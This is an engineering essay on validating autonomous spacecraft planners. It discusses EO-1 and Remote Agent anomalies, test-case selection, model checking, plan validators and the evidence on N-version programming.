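JPL's validation report sorts the roughly 25 anomalies on EO-1 into modelling, software, operator and hardware errors. It calls modelling errors the most common type but gives no totals by type. Of the 14 anomalies it describes individually, it labels six as software, five as modelling and three as operator errors, so modelling errors must have been more frequent among the rest. The labels are rough, because one "operator" anomaly came from a rule that the model lacked, and the team fixed two "modelling" anomalies by patching the scheduling algorithm.

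Testing missed many of the modelling errors because EO-1 had no high-fidelity testbed. *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, reports that the mission had saved money by doing most of its testing on the satellite before launch, and had only one testbed, with little memory. The autonomy team paid several hundred thousand dollars for three better ones, which took between six months and a year to get working. These still had no instruments, transceiver or solid-state recorder, so the team had to simulate those parts.

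A simulator behaves the way its programmers expect the hardware to behave. If the modeller has the same wrong expectation, the plan passes every test. In flight, for example, the instruments received the command to start recording several seconds after the executive, SCL, had issued it, which matters when an image takes only eight seconds. The simulated instruments had shown no such delay. The team compensated by having SCL send the command earlier. The testbed also produced a false alarm when its copy of the satellite's main processor kept restarting during practice downlinks, which had never happened in flight. Engineers reproduced the fault with ordinary ground commands and concluded that it was in the testbed.

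The anomaly count gives only a loose idea of reliability. EO-1 made more than 3,000 autonomous acquisitions by August 2005, or about 120 for every anomaly. But many anomalies were minor, some affected contacts instead of images, and the anomalies clustered after new software releases. EO-1 lost 11 images to a single anomaly. The count includes only problems that somebody noticed.

### Four anomalies in detail

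Tran and colleagues selected four cases to illustrate how the software responded when something went wrong. Four selected cases cannot establish a failure rate, but they show how a reasonable rule can produce a bad result.

On 1 April 2004, EO-1 took an image of Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. The software then had to extract certain spectral bands and run two analyses, one for snow, water, ice and land immediately afterwards and one for clouds an hour later. Neither analysis could start unless the extraction had succeeded. The extraction succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's time code made SCL's check time out, and SCL recorded a failure. Both programs then correctly applied the rule to this false record. CASPER had already committed the first analysis, so SCL blocked it, while CASPER still had time to remove the second from the plan. Tran and colleagues suggest checking several database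 records, rather than one, before treating a step as failed.

In the next case, on 15 July 2004 (14 July in JPL's account), SCL blocked the downlink because a rule required voltage and current readings that were valid only once the transceiver was on. The testbed had hidden the mistake because its simulated readings always had their "on" values. Operators had to start the downlink by hand. Another rule required a successful downlink before the recorder could be cleared, so SCL did not clear it, and the images stayed safe while the operators worked out what to do. The team repaired the model by deleting the voltage and current check.

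In the third case, on 31 January 2005, an unscheduled manual contact led CASPER to delete the next planned contact, because its model had a transition rule against switching on a transceiver that was already on. The operators switched the transceiver off when they had finished, which would have removed the conflict, but by then it was too close to the planned contact's start time for CASPER to restore it safely. The team deleted the transition rule.

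CASPER would have kept the contact if it had waited longer before repairing the plan. Tran and colleagues mention experimental work on delaying repairs this way, but this never flew on EO-1. In a later paper, Chien and colleagues note that the autonomy software treats manual commands as unexplained changes, and that suppressing its response to them would be better.

The last case occurred on 26 February 2005, after the spacecraft imaged an area in Peru. SCL commanded the cover of the Advanced Land Imager to close, detected no confirmation and sent the command again. The cover had closed the first time, but a burst of processor activity had kept SCL from updating its record. Repeating the command did no harm, and it would have been the right response if the cover had stuck. Tran and colleagues again propose a second source of information, as with Hyperion's covers, which have one reading for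 open or closed and another for how far they have opened.

### Rules missing from the model

None of these four cases involved a safety rule missing from the software. Missing rules are harder to study because a plan that breaks one looks normal until the hazard occurs. The clearest example on EO-1 involved a rule that was missing even from the documentation.

In November 2003, the recorder switched itself off as the satellite was finishing an image out of contact with the ground. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on the testbed. They agreed to resume flight tests after three weeks even if they had not found the cause, and planned to image a ground station so they could watch live telemetry if the fault recurred. After two and a half weeks, they found the cause by reading the flight code. A background task that scrubs the memory had to run at least once every eight seconds, or fault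 protection would switch off the recorder. The autonomy software had taken the processor time this task needed. On the testbed, the processor had been 80 percent busy at the end of an image, but in flight it reached 100 percent.

No review of written flight rules could have revealed this limit. Operators had no reason to know about it either, because the original software had never loaded the processor so heavily.

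Another missing rule was known but difficult to encode. Every image needed a file number that no other image on the recorder was using, and people assigned these numbers by hand. On 6 December 2004, two consecutive images had the same number, and the recorder could not store the second. To represent this rule, CASPER would have needed the generalized timelines that the team had left out of the flight version. The team instead added a check to the ground program that prepared CASPER's goals. This repair was sound, but it left the rule out of CASPER's model, where an engineer would look for the satellite's constraints.

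Sometimes the rule was present but the data arrived too slowly for it to work. SCL was not supposed to stop the recorder while an instrument was still collecting data. On 11 August 2004, during a calibration, it stopped the recorder a couple of seconds too early. The two stop commands were so close together that SCL's database had not yet updated the instruments' state. The team moved the recorder's stop command later in CASPER's model, which gave the instruments time to finish.

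JPL describes no damage to the satellite in any of its 14 cases, but one came closer to a hazard than the four that Tran and colleagues chose. On 19 June 2005, while trying to separate two overlapping observations, CASPER committed an activity to open the instrument covers without the matching activity to close them. It then deleted later observations that conflicted with the open covers, but sent SCL the command to turn the satellite back towards the Earth, despite the rule against turning with open covers. SCL's script checked the covers and closed them before turning the satellite.

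Overlapping observations had already caused a failure on 21 February, when CASPER tried to separate two of them and left the satellite in a state that CASPER could not correct. It then deleted every image that followed until operators stopped the software. The team patched the scheduling algorithm, but overlapping observations caused the June anomaly as well. The satellite's safety in June depended on SCL having its own check and an up-to-date reading of the covers.

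### When removing a rule is sound

The repairs of July 2004 and January 2005 both removed a constraint. After the recorder switched off in November 2003, the team also weakened a safeguard so that a delayed memory task would produce an error message instead of a shutdown. That change was well justified, because the task had to work through the memory a certain number of times a day and a pause of a few seconds did not matter.

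Removing a rule is sound when the team knows which hazard it was meant to prevent and can show that the hazard is not real or that something else protects against it. Removing the transceiver's transition rule seems to meet this standard. Tran and colleagues call the removal "not ideal", but the team determined that it posed no risk to the satellite.

It is less clear that deleting the voltage and current check was right. As written, the check protected nothing, since it stopped the transceiver from being used at all. But a wrong voltage might still matter once the transceiver is on. The team could perhaps have run the check after switching the transceiver on and before starting the downlink, when the readings would be valid. Deleting it restored the downlinks but gave up whatever protection its author had intended.

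Engineers can also easily mistake a bad reading for a bad rule. On 26 February 2005, SCL's database showed a closed cover as open. If the next command had been a turn, the rule against turning with open covers would have delayed it needlessly. An engineer who saw this happen a few times might have concluded that the rule was too strict. But without the rule, SCL would have turned the satellite with its covers open on 19 June. Tran and colleagues proposed a better repair, which improves the reading and keeps the rule.

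Teams tend to loosen a model's rules after anomalies, because a rule that is too strict loses the mission an image or a contact, which someone then investigates, while a rule that is too loose has no visible effect until the hazard occurs. EO-1's team did tighten its constraints after the problems with the file numbers and the recorder's stop command, but both problems had produced visible errors.

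A major software release took three weeks to upload and days to check, and the team managed only four in about 18 months. Changing the model required only a new file and a restart, so deleting a line from it was one of the easiest repairs available, though not necessarily the best.

### Strict rules on Perseverance

Perseverance's team deliberately started with strict rules. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a first phase in which the onboard planner could shift, stretch or shorten activities but had to keep them in order. These restrictions limited what the planner could save. Once operators trusted the planner, lifting the restrictions became the team's highest strategic priority apart from urgent fixes. In the second phase, the planner could reorder activities within limits set by users. The team knew why the restrictions existed and had flight experience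 before removing them, whereas EO-1's team did not always have that knowledge and experience when it repaired its model.

The model still caused problems. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new planning system out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. The 25 include reports about ground tools and procedures, so the figure is not comparable with EO-1's 25. The causes included inconsistent power models and mistakes about which activities could run in parallel. Six reports concerned activities that failed, and Waldram attributes more than half of these to flaws in the heating data. The team caught far more problems on the ground than in flight. None forced the team to stop using the planner, which had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025, according to Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025).

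A cautious model can also cause the planner to drop activities. Many of the rover's mechanisms, for example, have to warm up before use. If the planner allows too little time, the mechanism may be too cold, but a long warm-up wastes energy and may delay the activity until it no longer fits its permitted window, in which case the planner drops it. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, call this a "nuisance dropped activity". When a heated activity's start time can shift by less than 15 minutes, the ground software now adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. This uses more energy but makes the heated activity less likely to miss its window.

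The ground model of the battery also usually predicts a lower charge than the rover really has. To work around this without weakening the battery limit, the team lets scientists mark an activity as optional, which keeps it out of the energy calculation on the ground. The onboard planner then runs it only if there is enough time and energy on the day. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully.

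## Testing whether the model contains the rules

Modelling errors appeared on EO-1 in flight even though the team had simulated more than six years of operations on the ground. One reason is that a planner is harder to test than a fixed command sequence. A ground team can run a fixed sequence on a testbed before the spacecraft executes the same commands. A planner's output depends on its goals and the state of the spacecraft, so the spacecraft may execute a plan that nobody has run before. The team can test only a sample of the possible plans, and then has to argue that the sample covers the different ways the planner can behave.

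*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the Remote Agent team tested its planner. The planner could fail by finding no plan within its time limit, called a failure to converge, or by returning a plan that broke a requirement. Ideally, the team would have proved that every plan the model allowed met the requirements, but it relied on tests instead. Smith and colleagues thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning that no program could settle it in every case.

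### Choosing test cases for Remote Agent

The team described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the camera's state, the number of asteroids to photograph and the duration of turns. A test engineer picked a few values for each, mostly by intuition. Even these values allow about 30 billion combinations, although some could never occur in flight.

The team used two methods to reduce this number. The all-values method starts from a baseline case known to produce a valid plan and changes one parameter at a time. With three parameters of three values each, it takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 cases. If a case fails, the tester knows which parameter caused the failure.

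The all-pairs method ensures that, for any two parameters, every combination of their values appears in at least one case. Because a single case covers many pairs, the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A system with 80 parameters needs just a few hundred cases. However, each case differs from the baseline in several ways, so the cause of a failure is harder to find. The team therefore first assumed that a failed all-pairs case had the same cause as a failed all-values case that shared one of its values.

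There were 119 all-values cases, 126 all-pairs cases and 22 extra cases for the planner's interfaces with other software. (Smith and colleagues give the total as 289, which is 22 more than these numbers add up to.)

All-pairs testing can miss a defect that appears only when three particular values occur together. One defect in Remote Agent depended on how long the ion engine took to start, how long the spacecraft took to turn from its thrusting attitude to the first asteroid, and how much time was left before the next window for navigation images. The all-pairs tests missed it, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software.

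An example with invented numbers, in minutes, shows how this can happen:

| Case | Engine start-up | Turn | Time until window | Start-up plus turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 60 | 35 |

These four cases include every pair of values, and in all of them the start-up and the turn fit before the window opens. They don't fit if the start-up takes 20 minutes, the turn takes 15 and the window opens in 30, but no case has that combination, so a planner that handles it wrongly would pass all four tests. Smith and colleagues point out that the tester could have used an equation relating the three times to find the boundary, and so which values to try.

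### Checking the plans automatically

Reading hundreds of plans by hand would have taken too long, so the team used test oracles, programs that decide whether a test has passed. One oracle only checked whether the planner had produced a plan in time. The other loaded the plan into a database and checked it against requirements written in first-order logic, a notation for stating that something is true of every object of some kind or that such an object exists.

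In this notation, the rule that the ion engine may thrust only while the spacecraft holds the right attitude could look like this:

∀T [ Thrust(T) → ∃H ( Hold(H) ∧ heading(H) = heading(T) ∧ start(H) ≤ start(T) ∧ end(T) ≤ end(H) ) ]

For every thrusting token T, there must be an attitude-hold token H that has the same heading, starts no later than T and ends no earlier. To test a plan, the oracle looks for such a hold for each thrusting token. If the engine thrusts from minute 10 to minute 40 but the hold ends at minute 35, the oracle finds no suitable H and reports the thrusting token. Checking a plan is much easier than planning, because the oracle doesn't have to search for a plan.

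The formula has the same content as a compatibility in the planner's model. The team had a program convert all the model's constraints into formulas like this one, and checked each plan against them. These checks tested whether the planning program enforced the model, but could not show that the model was right. If the modeller had forgotten that the headings must match, that requirement would have been missing from the generated formula too.

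The team therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements for the oracle, and spacecraft experts reviewed them in English. This was the only step that compared the plans with something other than the model. It was not fully independent, because the planning team wrote both the requirements and the model and could have made the same mistake in each. The experts might have noticed such a mistake, but they would not have noticed an error in translating a correct English sentence into logic.

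Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* reports that a group at JPL applied a similar method to records of complete Remote Agent runs. The group wrote flight rules as database queries, which took around two minutes each to run, and found that all of the roughly 60 records complied.

### What the Remote Agent tests found

Smith and colleagues counted the defects by type and by how the team found them. The category "other ways" covers the interface cases and chance discoveries during development.

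| Type of defect | All-values cases | Added by all-pairs cases | Other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interfaces | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning program | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The two selected sets together found 88 percent of the defects in the first two rows, but only about half of those in the interfaces and the planning program. In those first two rows, they found 32 of the 33 defects that kept the planner from finding a plan, but only 42 of the 51 (82 percent) that led to an incorrect plan. The second figure matters more for flight rules. Both figures are shares of the defects the team knew about, so the true shares may be lower.

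The all-pairs cases were most useful for finding failures to converge. Smith and colleagues suggest that these failures often result from several constraints interacting, so changing a single parameter is less likely to trigger them.

Each round of testing took about six work-weeks, but running the cases took only half a day of that. About three weeks went into updating and debugging the test cases and tools, because the model and the planner's inputs kept changing. Most of the rest went into working out why cases had failed, because the oracles reported failures but not their causes. This was hardest when the planner had found no plan, because the tester had nothing to inspect.

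With so few cases, the team concentrated on the goals it expected to use in flight. This was risky, because the project replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one shortly before the flight. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new scenario exposed no new bugs, and in another that its tighter schedule caused new cases in which the planner failed to converge. Once the final scenario was set, the team identified 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change and ran 88 more cases around them, which revealed two more bugs.

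The planner made no errors in flight, but two short runs are little evidence of reliability. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of it. They estimate that an all-pairs test of the possible sets of goals, with up to three goals of each type, would have needed only 175 cases to cover 140 parameters. They also propose measuring coverage by counting how many of the model's constraints the tests exercise. This would identify untested constraints, but the tests could exercise every constraint in a model that still lacks a flight rule.

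### Random scenarios and a safety monitor for EO-1

Cichy, Chien and colleagues had little time or money for testing EO-1's software, so they put safety first. They could tolerate losing an image but not endangering the satellite. Each test case covered seven days of operations. If every parameter had only a normal value and a failure value, there would have been 2³⁶ combinations, or more than 68 billion. Tests took a few hours on average, and at three hours each, one computer would have needed over 20 million years to run them all.

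Like the Remote Agent team, Cichy and colleagues started from a baseline scenario and varied it. They divided the values of each parameter into nominal, off-nominal (unusual but acceptable) and extreme. Taking an image normally lasted about eight seconds, for example, and the extreme values were 0 and 60. A program drew random values, about 95 percent of them nominal or off-nominal, and the team could shift the distributions to draw extreme values more often. In further tests, the simulator changed the satellite's state during a run, at times unrelated to any command, to imitate faults and events that CASPER's model did not include.

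Random selection does not guarantee that every pair of values appears, but a long series of random tests will include some combinations of three or more values that an all-pairs set would leave out.

The team ran more than six years of simulated operations in the first six months. Before a new version of the software could fly, it had to complete, without an identified failure, a simulated year on ordinary workstations, a month on single-board computers with the flight operating system and a week on the flight testbeds. Unlike the workstations, the flight testbeds could not run faster than real time, so the most realistic equipment got the least testing. This may help explain why several later anomalies involved delays of a few seconds.

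On the faster machines, a simulator checked the activities against the constraints in CASPER's own model. To look for errors in that model, the team wrote a separate program, the safety monitor, whose developers had no knowledge of CASPER's or SCL's models. The monitor read only the commands that the software issued to the spacecraft, and used them to keep track of relevant states, such as whether the instrument covers were open. The team treated every violation as a high-priority defect.

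If someone had typed 29 minutes into CASPER's model, the simulator would have accepted a 25-minute observation. The safety monitor would have reported the observation, provided its own limit was right. But the monitor's rules came from the same safety and model reviews as the constraints in CASPER's model, so it could catch a rule someone had encoded wrongly or forgotten to encode, but not a hazard the reviews had missed.

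### Searching all the behaviours of a model

Tests can reveal errors in a planning model, but they cannot show that it has none. A model checker can, in principle, because it searches everything the model allows. The user states a property, such as "the satellite never turns with its covers open". The program starts from the initial state, follows every possible transition and records the states it has visited. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it returns the steps that led there, called a counterexample.

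First, someone has to translate the planning model into a form that the model checker can read. In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund developed a translation for the modelling language of Remote Agent's planner. It turns each timeline into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with a clock, and each value the timeline can take becomes a state. In their example, a rover needs between 3 and 9 time units to pick up a rock. The clock restarts when the rover begins, and the rover's automaton must leave the "picking up" state when the clock is between 3 and 9. Constraints between timelines become transitions that two automata have to make together. When the rover finishes, for example, the rock's automaton must switch from "on the ground" to "with the rover".

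A simplified version of EO-1's rule that the covers must be closed during a turn shows how the search works. The covers are open or closed, and the satellite is holding its attitude or turning, so there are four combinations. Suppose the modeller required the covers to be closed only when a turn starts. From "closed and holding", the model checker can reach "closed and turning", and from there opening the covers leads to the forbidden combination, "open and turning". The model checker returns those two steps. A test would find this error only if it happened to open the covers during a turn.

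If the modeller instead requires the covers to stay closed for the whole turn, the search ends after reaching only three of the four combinations. No plan that follows this model can break the rule, whatever its goals.

The number of combinations limits this method. Ten timelines with four values each have about a million combinations, and twenty have about a trillion, not counting the clocks. Some model checkers handle whole sets of states at once, which helps with some models but not others.

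Pecheur reports an experiment with three model checkers on a small robot model written in the language of Remote Agent's planner. The experiment revealed several flaws that testing had missed. The fastest program, SMV, needed 0.05 seconds and the other two about 30 seconds, but the researchers had left out all timing information. Khatib and colleagues kept the timing but found that complete planning models were "much too complex for a complete translation". They proposed checking simplified models, which someone would first have to build. The published successes with the planner's language therefore involve small examples, not the model that flew on Deep Space 1.

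Simplifying the model also weakens the evidence from a search that finds no violations, because the simplification may have removed a flaw. If the search does find a violation, engineers can trace it and check whether the real model has the same flaw. Pecheur notes that some people therefore regard model checking as a way to prove systems wrong rather than right.

### Model checking at the scale of a mission

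Researchers at JPL later built on a method by Smith and Holzmann and wrote a program that automatically translates ASPEN models for the model checker Spin. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues first demonstrate the program on a small model of a rover that drills into the ground and sends its results to a spacecraft. They used Spin to try to prove that no plan ever finishes sending data, expecting a valid plan as the counterexample. Spin returned a plan in which the rover sent its data before it had drilled, because the model lacked a constraint that the data buffer must be full before the rover sends anything.

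After the researchers added the constraint, Spin found no plan. Drilling used 70 units of energy and sending the data used 30, which was all that the battery's initial 75 units and one charge of 25 could supply. But the model also required at least 10 units to remain in the battery. The researchers raised the initial charge and the battery's capacity by 10 units each, and Spin then found a valid plan. It also confirmed that no plan could send data without drilling first.

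They then applied the program to EO-1's model, which had about 7,300 lines and well over 100 activities. The modellers worried that one activity might read from the recorder while another was writing to it. Spin checked 10 million states in about 12 minutes. A longer run covered 2.5 billion states in 2.6 days, or eight hours with eight processors. Spin found no violation.

This is a far larger sample than any test campaign could provide, but neither run covered all the states. The translation also left out durations and kept only the order of events. That was acceptable for the question about the recorder, but it meant Spin could not have checked the 19-minute limit on Hyperion. A person also has to rewrite for Spin any calculations that the ASPEN model leaves to external code.

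Checking a single finished plan is easier than checking everything a model allows, and it can still reveal that a rule is missing from the model. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues translated both the model and the finished plans of their Mars Express planner for two model checkers. They found that some plans broke the rule on the spacing of maintenance windows, a rule the timeline model did not contain. The cause was a subtle bug in the optimisation, which they fixed by changing some of its parameters. The same kind of check could also run on every plan in operation.

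### Recent work on formal guarantees

A model checker is a complicated program that may have bugs. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) addresses this for planning problems that have no solution. The method translates the problem into timed automata and runs a fast model checker. A separate program then checks a certificate, which is evidence for the model checker's answer. Wang and Abdulaziz verified their implementation of the translation with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The certificate checker has been verified in the same way, so the user does not have to trust the model checker.

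An engineer could use such a method to check a flight rule by making a violation of the rule the goal, for instance "the satellite is turning and its covers are open". If that planning problem has no solution, no plan in the model can break the rule.

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, a planner may only be able to guarantee that a violation is improbable. Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations*, study this for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure the Earth's gravity. The satellites gradually lose altitude, at a rate that depends on the Sun's activity, and have little fuel for raising their orbit. The researchers impose two rules: the satellites must not manoeuvre more often than every three months, and they must never drop below 300 km. They write both as one formula:

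□ [ (manoeuvre → ¬(X manoeuvre ∨ XX manoeuvre)) ∧ ¬ below300 ]

□ means "always", X means "in the next step" and XX means "in the step after that". Each step is one month, so a manoeuvre rules out another in the following two months.

Their method first finds the policy (a choice of action for every situation) with the highest expected scientific value, ignoring the formula. It then calculates the probability that the satellites obey the formula under that policy, and accepts the policy only if the probability is high enough. In simulation, the probability of falling below 300 km was almost zero, and the probability of finishing above 425 km was 95 percent.

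These numbers may overstate the safety of the policy the researchers selected. The paper's equation for the safety probability uses the safest action at each step, not the action that the policy prescribes. If the researchers calculated it that way, they found the highest safety probability that any policy could achieve. The paper also gives an average final altitude of 410 km for its simulated scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with a 95 percent chance of an altitude above 425 km.

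### Requirements that nobody stated

All of these methods check a planner, its model or its plans against stated requirements. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements may have been incomplete. A proof has the same weakness as a test, because a theorem prover can show that a model satisfies a formula but not that engineers have written all the formulas they need.

The eight-second limit on EO-1's memory-scrubbing task was one such unstated requirement. The safety monitor could not have had a rule about it, and because the monitor read only commands, it could not detect how busy the processor was. Running more random scenarios on the workstations would not have helped either, because they had a different processor and operating system.

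A simulator that does not depend on the planner's model can reveal some unstated requirements, because it can show harmful effects that no rule mentions. The flight testbeds for EO-1 had one called Virtual Satellite, written by other developers, that included states and resources neither CASPER nor SCL modelled. It could only show effects that its developers had thought to simulate.

People who read the plans can also notice problems that no requirement covers. For example, the Deep Space 1 project objected to Remote Agent switching the camera off after each use. The oracle could have reported this only if someone had already written a requirement against it.

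## Whether a rule-respecting plan still needs an independent check

Tests before launch cover only some of the plans a planner could produce, so a mission can also check each plan before it runs. Whether this is worth doing depends on what could still be wrong with a plan that satisfies the planner's model.

### From a valid plan to a safe spacecraft

The argument that such a plan is safe has four steps:

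1. The search enforces the model, so every finished plan satisfies the model's constraints.
2. The model entails the written flight rules, meaning that any plan that satisfies the model also obeys the rules.
3. The written rules cover the hazards.
4. The spacecraft executes the plan as written.

Smith and colleagues rely on the first two steps in their account of testing Remote Agent's planner, and add that someone must also validate the requirements. The fourth step failed on Deep Space 1 in May 1999, when the executive deadlocked and did not end the thrust.

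The table takes one invented failure of each step, using the 19-minute limit on EO-1's Hyperion imager, and lists which checks could catch it.

| Failure | Validator using the planner's model | Separately written rule checker | Human reviewer | Fault protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: a bug in the search lets through a 25-minute period | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the reviewer knows the limit | Yes, in flight |
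| Step 2: the model has 29 minutes instead of 19, and CASPER schedules 25 | No | Yes, unless it has the same error | Probably, if the reviewer knows the limit | Yes, in flight |
| Step 3: an ageing detector now overheats after 15 minutes | No | No | Only if the reviewer knows about the detector | Only if it monitors temperature |
| Step 4: the turn-off command gets lost | No | No | No | Yes |

A validator that uses the planner's own model helps only with the first step. Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself". Fault protection has the most "yes" entries, but it acts only when the spacecraft is already close to harm. On EO-1 its job was to protect the satellite, so it would not have stopped a plan that merely ruined an image.

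### The case against checking again

If the search enforces the model, a validator that rechecks the same constraints will never find a violation, and it uses processor time that a spacecraft can rarely spare. Extra checks can also do harm. SCL, EO-1's executive, blocked a good downlink in July 2004 because of a mistaken check, and waiting for its checks sometimes left instruments on too long.

When a separately written checker rejects a plan, either the planner or the checker may be wrong, and the onboard software cannot tell which. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two systems that avoid this problem by responding safely to any disagreement. In the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. The crew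 can then land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if the programs disagree.

A spacecraft can often wait safely when a checker rejects its plan. Remote Agent's executive had an idle state in which it could wait indefinitely without harming Deep Space 1, so rejecting a plan would have meant losing observations but not the probe. But a probe that has to fire its engine to enter orbit cannot wait, and wrongly rejecting the plan for that burn could result in the loss of the mission.

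### The case for checking again

Planners are large programs, and they have bugs. Of the defects Smith and colleagues counted, 57 were in Remote Agent's planning program itself. After the 2014 International Planning Competition, the organisers published a list of errors found in the competing planners, with corrected code.

A planner can also wrongly report that no plan exists. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz built a planner around a translation step they had proved correct, and used it to test a leading planner of the same type. The leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no solution of a certain length. A plan validator cannot catch this error, because there is no plan to check. In ordinary operations, the error would cause the mission to lose an observation. It is more serious if engineers test a flight rule by asking the planner for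 a plan that breaks it, because a false "no solution" would then look like evidence of safety.

A checker does not have to search for a plan, so it can be simple enough for people to read, test or even prove correct. Checkers tend to grow, however, and they lose this advantage if they stop being simple.

### How a plan validator works

*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a widely used validator of the same name for plans in PDDL, the standard language of planning research. VAL steps through the plan in time order from the initial state. At each action, it tests whether the preconditions hold, then applies the effects to the state. At the end, it tests whether the plan has reached its goals. For an action with a duration, VAL treats the start and end as separate events and also tests the conditions that must hold in between.

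Those intermediate conditions are difficult when a quantity changes continuously, as a battery's charge does. One of Howey and colleagues' examples requires

t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0

for all times t between 0 and 3. At t = 0 the left side is 1, and at t = 3 it is 73, so a program that tested only the two ends would accept the plan. But at t = 1 the left side is −1. To be sure, VAL has to find every point at which the expression crosses zero, which in general is a hard mathematical problem. Howey and colleagues therefore restrict the kinds of change that a model may contain. A validator that has to solve equations like these is no longer a very simple program.

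VAL can also check plans that people write. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) applies it to operations plans for Beagle 2, a small Mars lander that failed during its landing in December 2003. One plan called for close-up and microscope images of a rock nicknamed "peanuts". VAL rejected it because nothing in the plan focused the microscope or brought the arm close enough to the rock. It proposed adding a focusing activity of about 33 minutes and another arm movement. The focusing activity had an unmet condition of its own, but VAL was designed to stop after one round of advice so the operator could accept or reject each change.

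### Errors in the validators

Validators have bugs too. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports that the validator VAL could accept an incorrect plan. In one example, an action requires a relation P between the objects OA and OB, but in the current state P holds only between O and AOB. VAL treated these as the same fact, perhaps because both pairs of names read OAOB when run together. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 problems from past competitions. INVAL, a validator written to follow PDDL's definition more closely, could run forever on certain models.

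The wrong verdicts had not shown up on the competition problems, so Abdulaziz and Lammich argue for proving validators correct rather than relying on tests. They wrote a mathematical definition of a valid plan in 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL and 163 for INVAL. They then wrote a faster program and used a theorem prover to show that it accepts a plan exactly when the plan meets the definition. The program ran about as fast as VAL and much faster than INVAL.

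The proof does not cover the part of the program that reads the input files, and people still have to judge whether the 50 lines describe what they mean by a valid plan. The 2018 validator did not handle activities with durations, so it could not have checked the limit on Hyperion. Researchers have since verified a validator that does handle them. More importantly, such a proof strengthens only the first step of the safety argument.

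### One error in two checks

The puzzling cover condition for Hyperion calibrations illustrates how one error could defeat two checks, because EO-1's code generator copied the condition from CASPER's model into SCL's script. Cichy and colleagues print both versions. Without the conditions on the recorder, they look like this:

```
CASPER's model
  // when the hyperion cover is open
  ycovrstat must_be "closed"

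SCL's script
  -- that the hyperion cover is open
  verify ycovrstat = closed
```

The comment and the condition contradict each other in both versions. The paper does not show that the flight code was wrong, and the mistake could be in the comment. The paper also lists a "dark calibration" among the satellite's first autonomous activities, and a dark calibration normally needs the cover shut to keep out light.

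Suppose, though, that the condition was wrong and the calibration needed an open cover. CASPER, SCL and a validator using CASPER's model would all have accepted a calibration with the cover closed, but only because all three took the condition from the same line. Fault protection would not have responded either, since a closed cover endangers nothing.

This is a common-cause failure, in which a single error defeats several safeguards at once. A separately written checker that required an open cover would have caught the error. But if the comment was wrong, a checker written from it would have blocked every correct calibration. Someone has to find out which version is right. The programs ignore comments, but a person who reads the listing might notice the mismatch.

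### Separate authors, shared mistakes

A mission can avoid copied errors by having different people write the checker. Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace this idea to an analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers in the early nineteenth century. How much separate authorship helps depends on how often separately written programs fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 tests, which differed between programs so that testing would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results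 with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs, eight failed.

Some overlap would occur by chance even if the failures were independent. To calculate how much, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i failed. The probability that no program fails on a given input is

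P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If P₀ is the probability that no program fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails, the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would happen by chance on about 127 of a million inputs. The programs actually failed together about ten times as often, which is far too often for chance to explain.

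About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification.

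### The dispute over the experiment

N-version programming runs several versions of a program and takes the majority's answer, and some researchers hoped it would produce very reliable systems. Algirdas Avizienis, one of its leading advocates, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

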